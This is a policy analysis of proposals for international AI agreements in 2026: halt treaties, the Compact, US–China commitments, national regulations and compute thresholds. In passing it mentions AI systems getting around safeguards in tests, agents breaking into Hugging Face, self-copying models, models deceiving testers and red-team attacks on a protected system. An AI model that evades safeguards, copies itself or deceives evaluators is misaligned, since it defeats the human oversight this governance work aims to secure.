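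The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each had a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council that usually decides by majority vote. The two-country council would probably appeal more to Washington and Beijing, but it would let either of them block an inspection of its own suspected site. The larger council could order an inspection over their objections, if they were still willing to join the treaty.

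### The costs the authors accept

Scher and colleagues concede that under a halt, people would miss out on useful technology, the AI industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would lose its lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the treaty would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. This answers only part of the objection, because the losses would grow over time. If a halt prevented a more capable general model from helping scientists find a cancer treatment in 2030, patients that year would go without the treatment even though their hospitals could still use models from 2026.

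They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, inspect computers and approve training. But they argue that the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people could control a superintelligence that followed orders, and they might gain "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". To limit abuse, they suggest international controls, narrow legal powers and openness about how governments use them. The argument is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but for someone who doubts that it is coming, the treaty would create real surveillance to prevent a hypothetical dictatorship. Officials in an authoritarian state could also use interviews with AI researchers to find dissidents as well as forbidden experiments.

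Inspections could leak secrets too. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data or storage devices, requires logs of who has seen the data, and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. But the treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, so the Chinese government could lawfully obtain an American company's training methods. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version would keep details of a declared training run within the agency unless the run broke the treaty. This would protect companies better, but each government would have to trust the agency to spot violations.

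Another drawback is that the treaty would leave the chips intact. A country with 100,000 H100s that openly broke the treaty could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and 10²⁶ in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a country by a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI, and they rely on the other members to react quickly.

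In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that people could safely go on using existing models, which they thought could not yet do much to advance superintelligence research. Models have become far more capable since then. If governments adopted the treaty now, they would probably have to monitor what people do with existing models as well as prevent new training. Scher and colleagues describe such controls as more invasive, and warn that delay makes them more likely.

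### Whether the states that matter would join

A treaty this demanding might drive away the United States and China, the two countries it most needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

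The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to China to argue that a moratorium conflicts with national self-interest. In September 2025, a month before the Future of Life Institute's statement, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium.

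Compliance with a treaty would depend heavily on whether governments think they could control what they built. A government that expects a superintelligence to obey it has an enormous incentive to cheat, because it could gain the unrivalled power that Scher and colleagues warn about.

They admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. That prediction depends on persuading leaders, and the results so far are mixed. Aguirre notes that at the UN in September 2026, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

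Scher and colleagues describe six stages through which governments might halt dangerous AI development and eventually resume it, though they call this a hypothetical path and not a recommendation. First, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. Second, the two governments would confidentially tell each other about their most important AI systems every year and give notice of large training runs. Third, they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check compliance. The full treaty would take effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world would use the halt to solve the safety problems, and in the sixth it would build superintelligence.

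The first two stages would require no more of governments than the Compact does, so a supporter of a halt could reasonably back the Compact as a beginning. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, advise against smaller first steps in the notes to their draft treaty because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". Delay is also a problem by Scher and colleagues' own reasoning, since chips spread and algorithms improve while diplomats build trust.

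Suppose the Compact had a 40 per cent chance of adoption and would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 per cent, while a halt had a 5 per cent chance and would reduce it by 80 per cent. The expected reduction in risk would be 4 per cent for each. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the two chances are not independent. Early cooperation might make a halt easier to negotiate, or it might let leaders say they had already dealt with the problem.

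### How a halt would end

Most supporters of a halt want it to be temporary, though Scher and colleagues think it could last for decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include years of success in solving alignment problems (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how governments could write such conditions into a treaty. Meeting a *relaxation condition* raises the compute limit, perhaps as one of several gradual increases, while meeting a *termination condition* ends the treaty. The eight earlier arms control and environmental agreements that Finke surveys offer little help, because none includes a condition for ending the agreement because it has succeeded. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

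Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well the condition shows that the danger has fallen, even when companies try to meet it only on paper. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell it has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom it leaves each government to change its mind, and *precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

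A fixed expiry date for the limits is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the danger may be just as great when the date arrives, and developers could spend the final year preparing to race. The limits could instead end after a period without AI accidents, but such a period is only weak evidence that stronger models would be safe, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident on purpose.

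Scher and colleagues include another possible condition, the creation of a single global AI project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces the idea of an international monopoly to plans for atomic energy in the 1940s. A single project would remove the pressure to race, but it would still have to decide when to build more capable models. Finke also warns that the project could become powerful compared with the governments that created it, which might make them reluctant to set it up.

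The only option Finke grades as highly accurate is progress in preparedness, meaning both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. But it is hard to decide how much progress is enough. For example, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) invited testers to attack a protected AI system, and in 3,000 hours no tester got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public, several people beat it within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits on the basis of the first result would have been premature.

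Finke therefore recommends starting with the limits and working out the conditions for relaxing them later. Members would create an organisation to propose those conditions within five years. If they could not agree by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. This favours the least cautious member, which could end the treaty by refusing every proposal and then the extension. Scher and colleagues' treaty would instead continue by default. It has no end date, and either the United States or China could block an amendment to lift the ban, even if nearly everybody else thought AI had become safe.

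Finke would also let a country leave after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. A country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume training by the time the outsider was ready. If the treaty required twelve months' notice, the outsider could have an eight-month head start.

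The four-month figure assumes that members can't foresee or prevent the outsider's expansion, and that the limit is high enough to require a large data centre. It would not apply to a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 H100s could reach in about twelve days. An outsider could probably install that many chips in an existing building in much less than four months.

Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice because a country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving, and the other members would need time to check that it had. Even after it left, they could attack its data centres if it tried to build superintelligence. A government afraid of falling behind would find Finke's terms much easier to accept. But if the United States or China left under those terms, the other would have only four months to persuade it not to restart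 the race.

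## The case against a global agreement, and how far governments agree

Opponents of any global agreement argue that governments should not sign one because a rival might cheat or walk out. The most powerful of these opponents is the United States government. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

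American officials had taken this position for at least a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set it out at the UN in September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. At a summit in New Delhi the following February, he said AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", Common Dreams reported.

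### What signing could cost

Any treaty restrains the governments that keep it more than those that break it. Opponents can add that, of the two leading countries, China could cheat more easily than the United States. An American official who told a company to fake its test results would have to worry about whistleblowers, reporters and courts much more than a Chinese official would.

A treaty also helps only if each country would gain from testing if the other did too, as in the earlier example of two rivals who both lose by racing. That example used invented numbers, and an opponent of a treaty can reasonably doubt that real governments face the same situation.

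Trump's own objection was mainly about growth. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He said the United States would watch AI through the Department of Justice and keep its lead.

The Compact's tests would probably reduce the leading country's advantage by less than this suggests. If an American company is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and has to wait 30 days before each release, its lead in public products shrinks to five months. The lead doesn't keep shrinking with every release, because researchers can work on the next model during the wait. If the rival has to wait as well, the lead stays at six months. A failed test is more serious, because the American company might then spend half a year on repairs while a rival whose model has the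 same flaw goes ahead.

Opponents also object to giving an international body powers that voters can't easily take back. A president can cancel an executive order in a day, but needs other governments' consent to change a treaty. The objection is strong against the Compact's second key if an international panel holds it, but weak against a shared register of incidents, which gives nobody power over a company. According to Schwab and colleagues, Anton Leicht thinks international instruments cannot bind a US federal government that treats sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative.

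China has its own version of the sovereignty argument. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 23 September that all countries should be free to choose AI technology as they see fit, and warned of unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Fu recommended open-source models, but the Compact's second key could stop a company from publishing a model's weights. The Chinese government could agree completely about biological weapons and still refuse to let a foreign panel decide whether a model's weights can be published.

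Safety rules could also protect the companies already at the top. If testing and secure storage cost every frontier developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a challenger with $200 million would spend 25 per cent. Large companies also have the staff to sit on the committees that write the tests, where they may recommend whatever they already do.

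A compute threshold exempts most small companies, but the rules reach a challenger just as it becomes a serious competitor. California's SB 53 addresses this by keeping its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As a result, a small company with a very dangerous model faces lighter rules than a large company. A global agreement could entrench the lead of some countries as well as some companies, if governments that already have frontier developers design the tests that everyone else must pass.

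Some people who would welcome an agreement think it is too early to get one. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful coordination isn't possible while private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions can't enforce anything. On this view, a cross-border AI crisis would have to come first. The events of 2026 are a mild test of that prediction. Within three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, about 20 governments had signed a declaration and the United States and China had agreed on an emergency channel, but none of them had accepted a binding international rule.

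Trump also attacked the people giving the warnings, telling the General Assembly that those who had predicted disaster from global warming were "the same people" now predicting that AI would kill everyone. This criticism of forecasters' records doesn't apply to everyone who was worried that week. A day later, the heads of two companies that sell AI gave the Security Council a very similar warning.

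### What the eight jurisdictions require

The Strategic Foresight Group replies to the sceptics that governments have already started doing what the Compact would ask of them. It bases this on eight jurisdictions: Brazil, China, the EU, India, South Africa, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. GCSP's article gives much of the evidence, but it counts very different documents as signs of convergence, including a South Korean statute, a discussion draft in the US Congress, a Chinese committee's standards and the internal policy of a company in Abu Dhabi.

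The main American federal measure is the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which covers voluntary government access to models. GCSP notes that the scheme is built around cybersecurity. Evaluators who concentrate on hacking could miss a model's ability to help with a pathogen. In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan discussion draft with no legal force.

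The binding American rules come from states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California does not set the tests and cannot block a release under this law.

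New York's RAISE Act sets the same 72-hour deadline that GCSP proposes as an international standard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 no company has to meet the deadline yet. California allows 15 days. State laws may also not last. Republican members of Congress tried in 2025 to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, and failed only in the Senate, according to Common Dreams.

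The EU's rules are the strictest of the eight. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice fills in the details, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it binds only the companies that sign it. Europe has not yet produced the formal technical standards that would give developers a recognised way to prove compliance.

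The EU and California would not always report the same events. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others (2026), which found that California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" have no direct counterparts in the European rules. It also found that neither system has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, a duty to report near misses, or a way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The Compact's incident exchange would include near misses, and irreversibility is central to the idea of an extreme risk, so even the most advanced laws leave out things the Compact's sponsors consider essential.

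South Korea's AI Framework Act has been in force since January 2026. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. Of the places Schwab and colleagues studied, they count only Korea and the EU as legally requiring developers across the whole economy to assess risks. An assessment is less demanding than an evaluation because a company can write one without rigorously testing what its model can do. Korea's strongest rules on reporting incidents apply only to particular sectors, and its government promised not to fine companies under the Act for at least the first year.

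China has more binding rules than the other countries outside Europe, but they mostly concern dangers other than extreme risks. Since August 2023 companies have needed a security assessment, much of it about forbidden content, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The tests for extreme risks that GCSP describes come from two non-binding frameworks, one by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI and the other by TC260, a national standards committee. Chinese network operators must by law report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours, but a model deceiving its testers without breaking into anything would probably not count as one.

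India has a similar gap. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary, while a binding 2022 cybersecurity order requires organisations to report attacks on their computer systems, including AI systems, within six hours. Schwab and colleagues found that many countries likewise require AI incidents to be reported through channels that governments built for other purposes. Such channels are quick to set up, but they cover only the kinds of incident that the original regulator was looking for.

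Schwab and colleagues found that Brazil had not enacted its main AI bill as of 30 July 2026, although GCSP's article counts it among the countries that have passed a law. The confusion may arise because the Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Brazil does have narrower binding resolutions, one on the courts' own use of AI and another on people who distribute synthetic campaign material, but neither places duties on developers of frontier models.

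South Africa is the clearest exception to the claim of convergence. Schwab and colleagues searched its statutes, guidance and strategies, checked with an expert, and found nothing on general-purpose AI in any of their four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). The only document that might have counted was a draft national AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026.

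The United Arab Emirates has guidance on risk assessment and some sectoral rules on evaluation, but Schwab and colleagues found no duty there to report serious incidents. GCSP's evidence for the country relies on G42's own framework, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

| Jurisdiction | Testing and assessment | Incident reporting | Binding on frontier developers? | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
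| United States (federal) | Up to 30 days' government access before release | No general duty | No | Order signed June 2026 |
| California | Companies publish their own risk assessments | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | January 2026 |
| New York | Companies publish safety frameworks | 72 hours | Yes, once in force | January 2027 |
| China | Security assessment for public services; extreme-risk tests in voluntary frameworks | Four hours for most serious cyber incidents; wider reporting in frameworks | Partly | August 2023 (assessment); November 2025 (cyber incidents) |
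| European Union | Evaluation of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Yes | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| India | Guidance | Guidance; six hours for cyber attacks | Cyber rule only | 2022 (cyber rule) |
| Brazil | Sectoral rules; main bill not enacted by 30 July 2026 | Sectoral rules | No duty to test | Not applicable |
| South Korea | Risk assessment for the largest models | Sectoral rules | Yes, for risk assessment | January 2026 |
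| South Africa | None | None | No | Not applicable |
| United Arab Emirates | Guidance and sectoral rules; G42's own framework | None | No | Not applicable |

Of the eight, only the EU already requires frontier developers both to test their models for extreme dangers and to report many kinds of serious incidents. A binding duty to run such tests would be new for the other seven.

The wider study supports the same conclusion. Of its 20 jurisdictions, 16 have provisions in at least three of the four areas, so governments are thinking about the same subjects. But Japan and Kenya cover all four without any binding law, and Chile and Nigeria have only proposals. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require the results to be shared with a named authority. Most of the bodies that evaluate models have no power to act on what they find.

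Prohibitions are a particular problem for the Compact. Schwab and colleagues found that national rules restrict what people do with AI nearly four times as often as they restrict what a system can do. If the Compact's accord bans dangerous systems as well as dangerous uses, few countries will have any experience enforcing the ban on systems.

Governments also share few definitions. Only the EU and Korea bring a model under their rules through a technical threshold or an official's designation. The other countries in the study that define general-purpose AI mostly describe it or name what it produces, such as synthetic text and images. The same model could therefore fall under the rules in Korea but not in India. The Compact's common protocol would have to resolve such differences before one country's certificate meant much in another.

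These results probably make the EU look slightly better than it should, because Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on EU law. The study also does not cover any secret testing of models that governments may be doing for their armed forces. Nearly all the rules in the table date from 2025 or 2026. Supporters of the Compact can fairly reply that countries had little time to pass laws about a new danger, and that most of those that acted moved in the same direction.

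### The September call

Governments came closest to endorsing the Compact's agenda in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September. Norway and Finland led it. The signatories mentioned recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards during tests and gaining access to real-world systems, and made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
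2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

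Under the first demand, companies would include "mandatory" tests in their protocols, but the signatories do not promise to pass laws that would make companies comply. The third demand is more ambitious than what the Compact's sponsors propose, since they have ruled out a centralised regulator, but the wording "explore creating" does not commit anyone to creating anything.

Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission, had signed the Call by the day it was published. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and Türkiye, and the Call remained open to others. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September.

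Three of the Compact's eight jurisdictions were on the first list: the EU (through the Commission), South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Korea were not. President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed the call for mandatory testing five months after his government withdrew its draft AI policy, while South Korea, which has one of the few binding laws, was absent. Signing a declaration is evidently quite a different decision from passing a law. A country with no frontier developer can call for tests that would place almost no burden on it.

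A missing signature doesn't prove opposition either. Stanciuc notes that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the British presidency of the G20. France convened the Security Council's meeting on AI two days after the Call appeared. President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", as Xinhua reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Macron also wanted every region to develop its own models and computing power, which fits less easily with tighter control.

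### Company heads at the Security Council

At the meeting on 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments for safeguards that their own companies would have to follow. According to AsiaOne, Amodei wanted world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse. His requests are close to the Compact's agenda but leave out mass manipulation.

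Their testimony complicates the argument that safety rules would cripple the American lead, since both men run companies that hold it. It is also what someone worried about rules entrenching the leading companies would expect. Both told the Council that no single company or country should end up with all the power of AI, but this can't settle the matter, because a company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still benefit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A better test would be whether they support rules that hurt their own companies, such as one giving an overseer the power to refuse a release.

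The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the company heads were right and that Britain would seek a single set of global standards through the G20. Kratsios replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He instead offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. That offer may appeal to governments that care more about access than catastrophe, and it gives them a reason not to join a treaty Washington dislikes.

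### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The American government is hostile to global schemes, but it has negotiated with China. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments then published almost identical commitments. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the dialogue and the channel.

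Even these texts differ slightly on what to call AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the two sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The Chinese version calls it AI. The name itself is unimportant, but the difference is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both have agreed.

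The written commitments are also limited. Neither government promised to test or limit models, or to tell the other about training runs. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to disclose. Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison is fair, because a hotline lets leaders talk during an emergency but does not oblige them to prevent one.

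Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The article does not present these proposals as a joint commitment, but it reports a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes contrasting approaches, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

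The boldest claim from Shenzhen was made orally by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on a month earlier.

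After Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting both recorded that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more weapons, but until Beijing confirms it, the Lima statement is better evidence of what China has accepted.

The United States and China are still competing over AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on those chips among the things that could test the détente. China could reasonably object to sharing information about its most advanced models with a country that is trying to stop it from building them.

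### How deep the agreement goes

Governments agree most readily that AI should stay under human control, and that terrorists should not get help with biological weapons. They agree less about the Compact's full list of dangers. The September Call concentrates on systems that escape safeguards and break into other systems, and does not mention biological weapons or mass manipulation. Loss of control is on China's agenda, at least in Xi's words, while Trump has mocked the idea "that robots are going to attack us". But his administration agreed to set up an incident channel with Beijing, so the American government may worry more than he suggests in his speeches.

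The most widely supported remedy is testing before release. The EU requires it, the United States invites it, Chinese frameworks recommend it and the signatories of the Call want it. But by "testing" a government could mean checking whether a model can hack, checking it for forbidden political content, or running a trial in which novices work with a harmless stand-in for a toxin. A model could pass one of these tests and fail another, so negotiators who agreed on testing in principle would still have most of their work to do.

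Few governments have agreed to accept binding duties. Neither the American federal government nor the Chinese government, whose agreement matters most, requires companies to test frontier models for the Compact's extreme risks. The Strategic Foresight Group is right that the same ideas have spread through very different political systems, but a binding Compact would do more than record what governments already do. Washington would have to accept in an international agreement the kind of compulsory control that it has rejected at home.

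The new American-Chinese channel is an easy way to test whether the two governments can go further, because they will have to decide which incidents to report. Both should want an immediate call if a model is copying itself onto computers in the other country, since a delay would hurt them both. Agreeing to report stolen model weights would be much harder. An American company that suspected Chinese hackers would not want its government to tell Beijing what investigators had found, and Beijing would have little reason to help. GCSP's list of critical incidents includes both, but the two governments might agree to report only self-copying models.

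## Whether extreme risks can be separated from other AI risks

If the United States and China agreed to report only self-copying models to each other, both would know fairly well what their agreement covered. A treaty on all the dangers the Compact addresses would need a similarly clear boundary, because a company has to know before it pays to train a model whether the rules will apply to it.

Severity alone does not separate extreme risks from other AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the expert survey on MIT's website, in which 272 specialists rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is less than 0.1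 per cent of a year's world output. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" also counted. A treaty covering all 18 risks would be close to the broad treaty the Compact's sponsors want to avoid.

Negotiators could instead draw the boundary by training compute, by what a model can do in tests, or by the kinds of incidents that companies must report.

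### What a compute threshold covers

The Strategic Foresight Group's suggested band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations is close to several figures that governments already use or have proposed.

| Text | Training compute (operations) | What the figure does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | Creates a presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Defines a frontier model | In force |
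| US executive order of 2023 | Above 10²⁶ | Required reports to the government | Revoked |
| Great American AI Act | Comparable to 10²⁶ | Would define the most powerful systems | Discussion draft |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act and decree | About 10²⁶ | Helps identify high-performance systems, along with ability and social effect | In force |
| China's TC260 framework | Near 10²⁶ | Marks a separate tier for advanced systems | Voluntary |

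The EU's figure is one tenth of the bottom of the band, and some well-known companies have models that fall between the two. Schwab and colleagues found that, on outside estimates, neither Mistral AI in France nor Cohere in Canada had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The EU therefore presumes that this model poses a systemic risk, but the Compact would not cover it.

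A developer can estimate training compute as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and a token is a piece of text, often part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the estimate counts only those active parameters.

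Suppose a company trains a model with 10¹² active parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens. Training would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is inside the band. But states would still have to choose a threshold within the band. The company would have to submit the model for testing if the threshold were 10²⁶, but not if it were 10²⁷, because training would use only about an eighth of that amount.

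GCSP's article pairs the band with "demonstrated capabilities well beyond the prior state of the art". If a model had to meet both conditions, the Compact would cover the first company to reach a dangerous ability but not a rival that matched it six months later, even though the rival's model would be just as useful to a terrorist. Meeting either condition ought to be enough for the Compact to apply.

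### Why any fixed figure goes out of date

The number of models above each figure is growing quickly. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ operations and could not rule out another 22. Only two were estimated to exceed 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong page, informally estimates Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 10²⁷, the top of the band, assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

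The EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff in July, about one for each model that Epoch AI had counted above the EU's threshold a year earlier, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

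Although a growing workload is a reason to raise a threshold, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match the model in the example two years later with a ninth of the compute, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Compact would not cover the new model, but the EU's rules would.

Progress may be faster than that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines estimates of models' abilities with their training compute and release dates, gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same ability would need only 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations after two years, which is also below the EU's threshold. But the estimates are very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

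*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether algorithms improve at a single rate, because the efficiency gains depend strongly on the size of the training run. It cites an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. For tiny runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may have been only twentyfold over the decade, or about 1.35-fold a year. At large scale, most of the measured gain came from one design change, the switch to the transformer. Negotiators therefore can't rely on a fixed annual cut in the treaty's compute threshold to match algorithmic progress.

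No single numerical threshold can track both dangerous models and the frontier of AI development. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon stays dangerous when a hundred companies can afford to train one. To keep covering such models, the treaty has to lower its threshold, which brings in more and more developers. Raising the threshold to cover only frontier models would exempt models with abilities that had caused widespread alarm a few years earlier.

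### Compute spent after the main training run

A model can also gain abilities after its main training. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it to another, which uses 3 × 10²⁵ more to teach it to work as a hacking agent. Neither company has used 10²⁶ operations, but together they have used 1.1 × 10²⁶. The Compact would need to count the total and specify which company must report it.

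Even a cumulative count would miss some changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. It also points to distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The cheaper model can have similar abilities while staying below the threshold.

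The compute used to run a model doesn't count towards these thresholds either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer or try many times. Answering takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 10¹² active parameters would use about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations on a 10,000-token answer and 2 × 10¹⁹ on a thousand attempts. Those attempts could make an occasional success dependable while using less than a millionth of 10²⁶ operations.

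Epoch AI estimates in a November 2026 *Data Insights* item that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

More training doesn't guarantee a more capable model, either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Ansari concludes that a compute threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine first but cannot be a whole system of regulation. That seems right, because a regulator can use the threshold to pick out a few dozen models from many thousands before anyone has tested them, but not to determine which of those are dangerous.

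### What tests of ability can establish

A capability threshold tracks the danger more directly than a compute threshold does. If testers get a model to take over a replica of a power company's control system, the model has that ability, however little compute was used to train it. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have prompted it badly, given it too few tools or stopped too early.

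Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 0.5 per cent of attempts. Testers who try 300 times have about a 22 per cent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one. The attacker also has to recognise the attempt that worked, which is much easier for a computer break-in than for a pathogen. A capability threshold therefore has to specify how many attempts, which tools and how much computing time the testers allow. Otherwise, two honest laboratories could reach opposite results on the same model.

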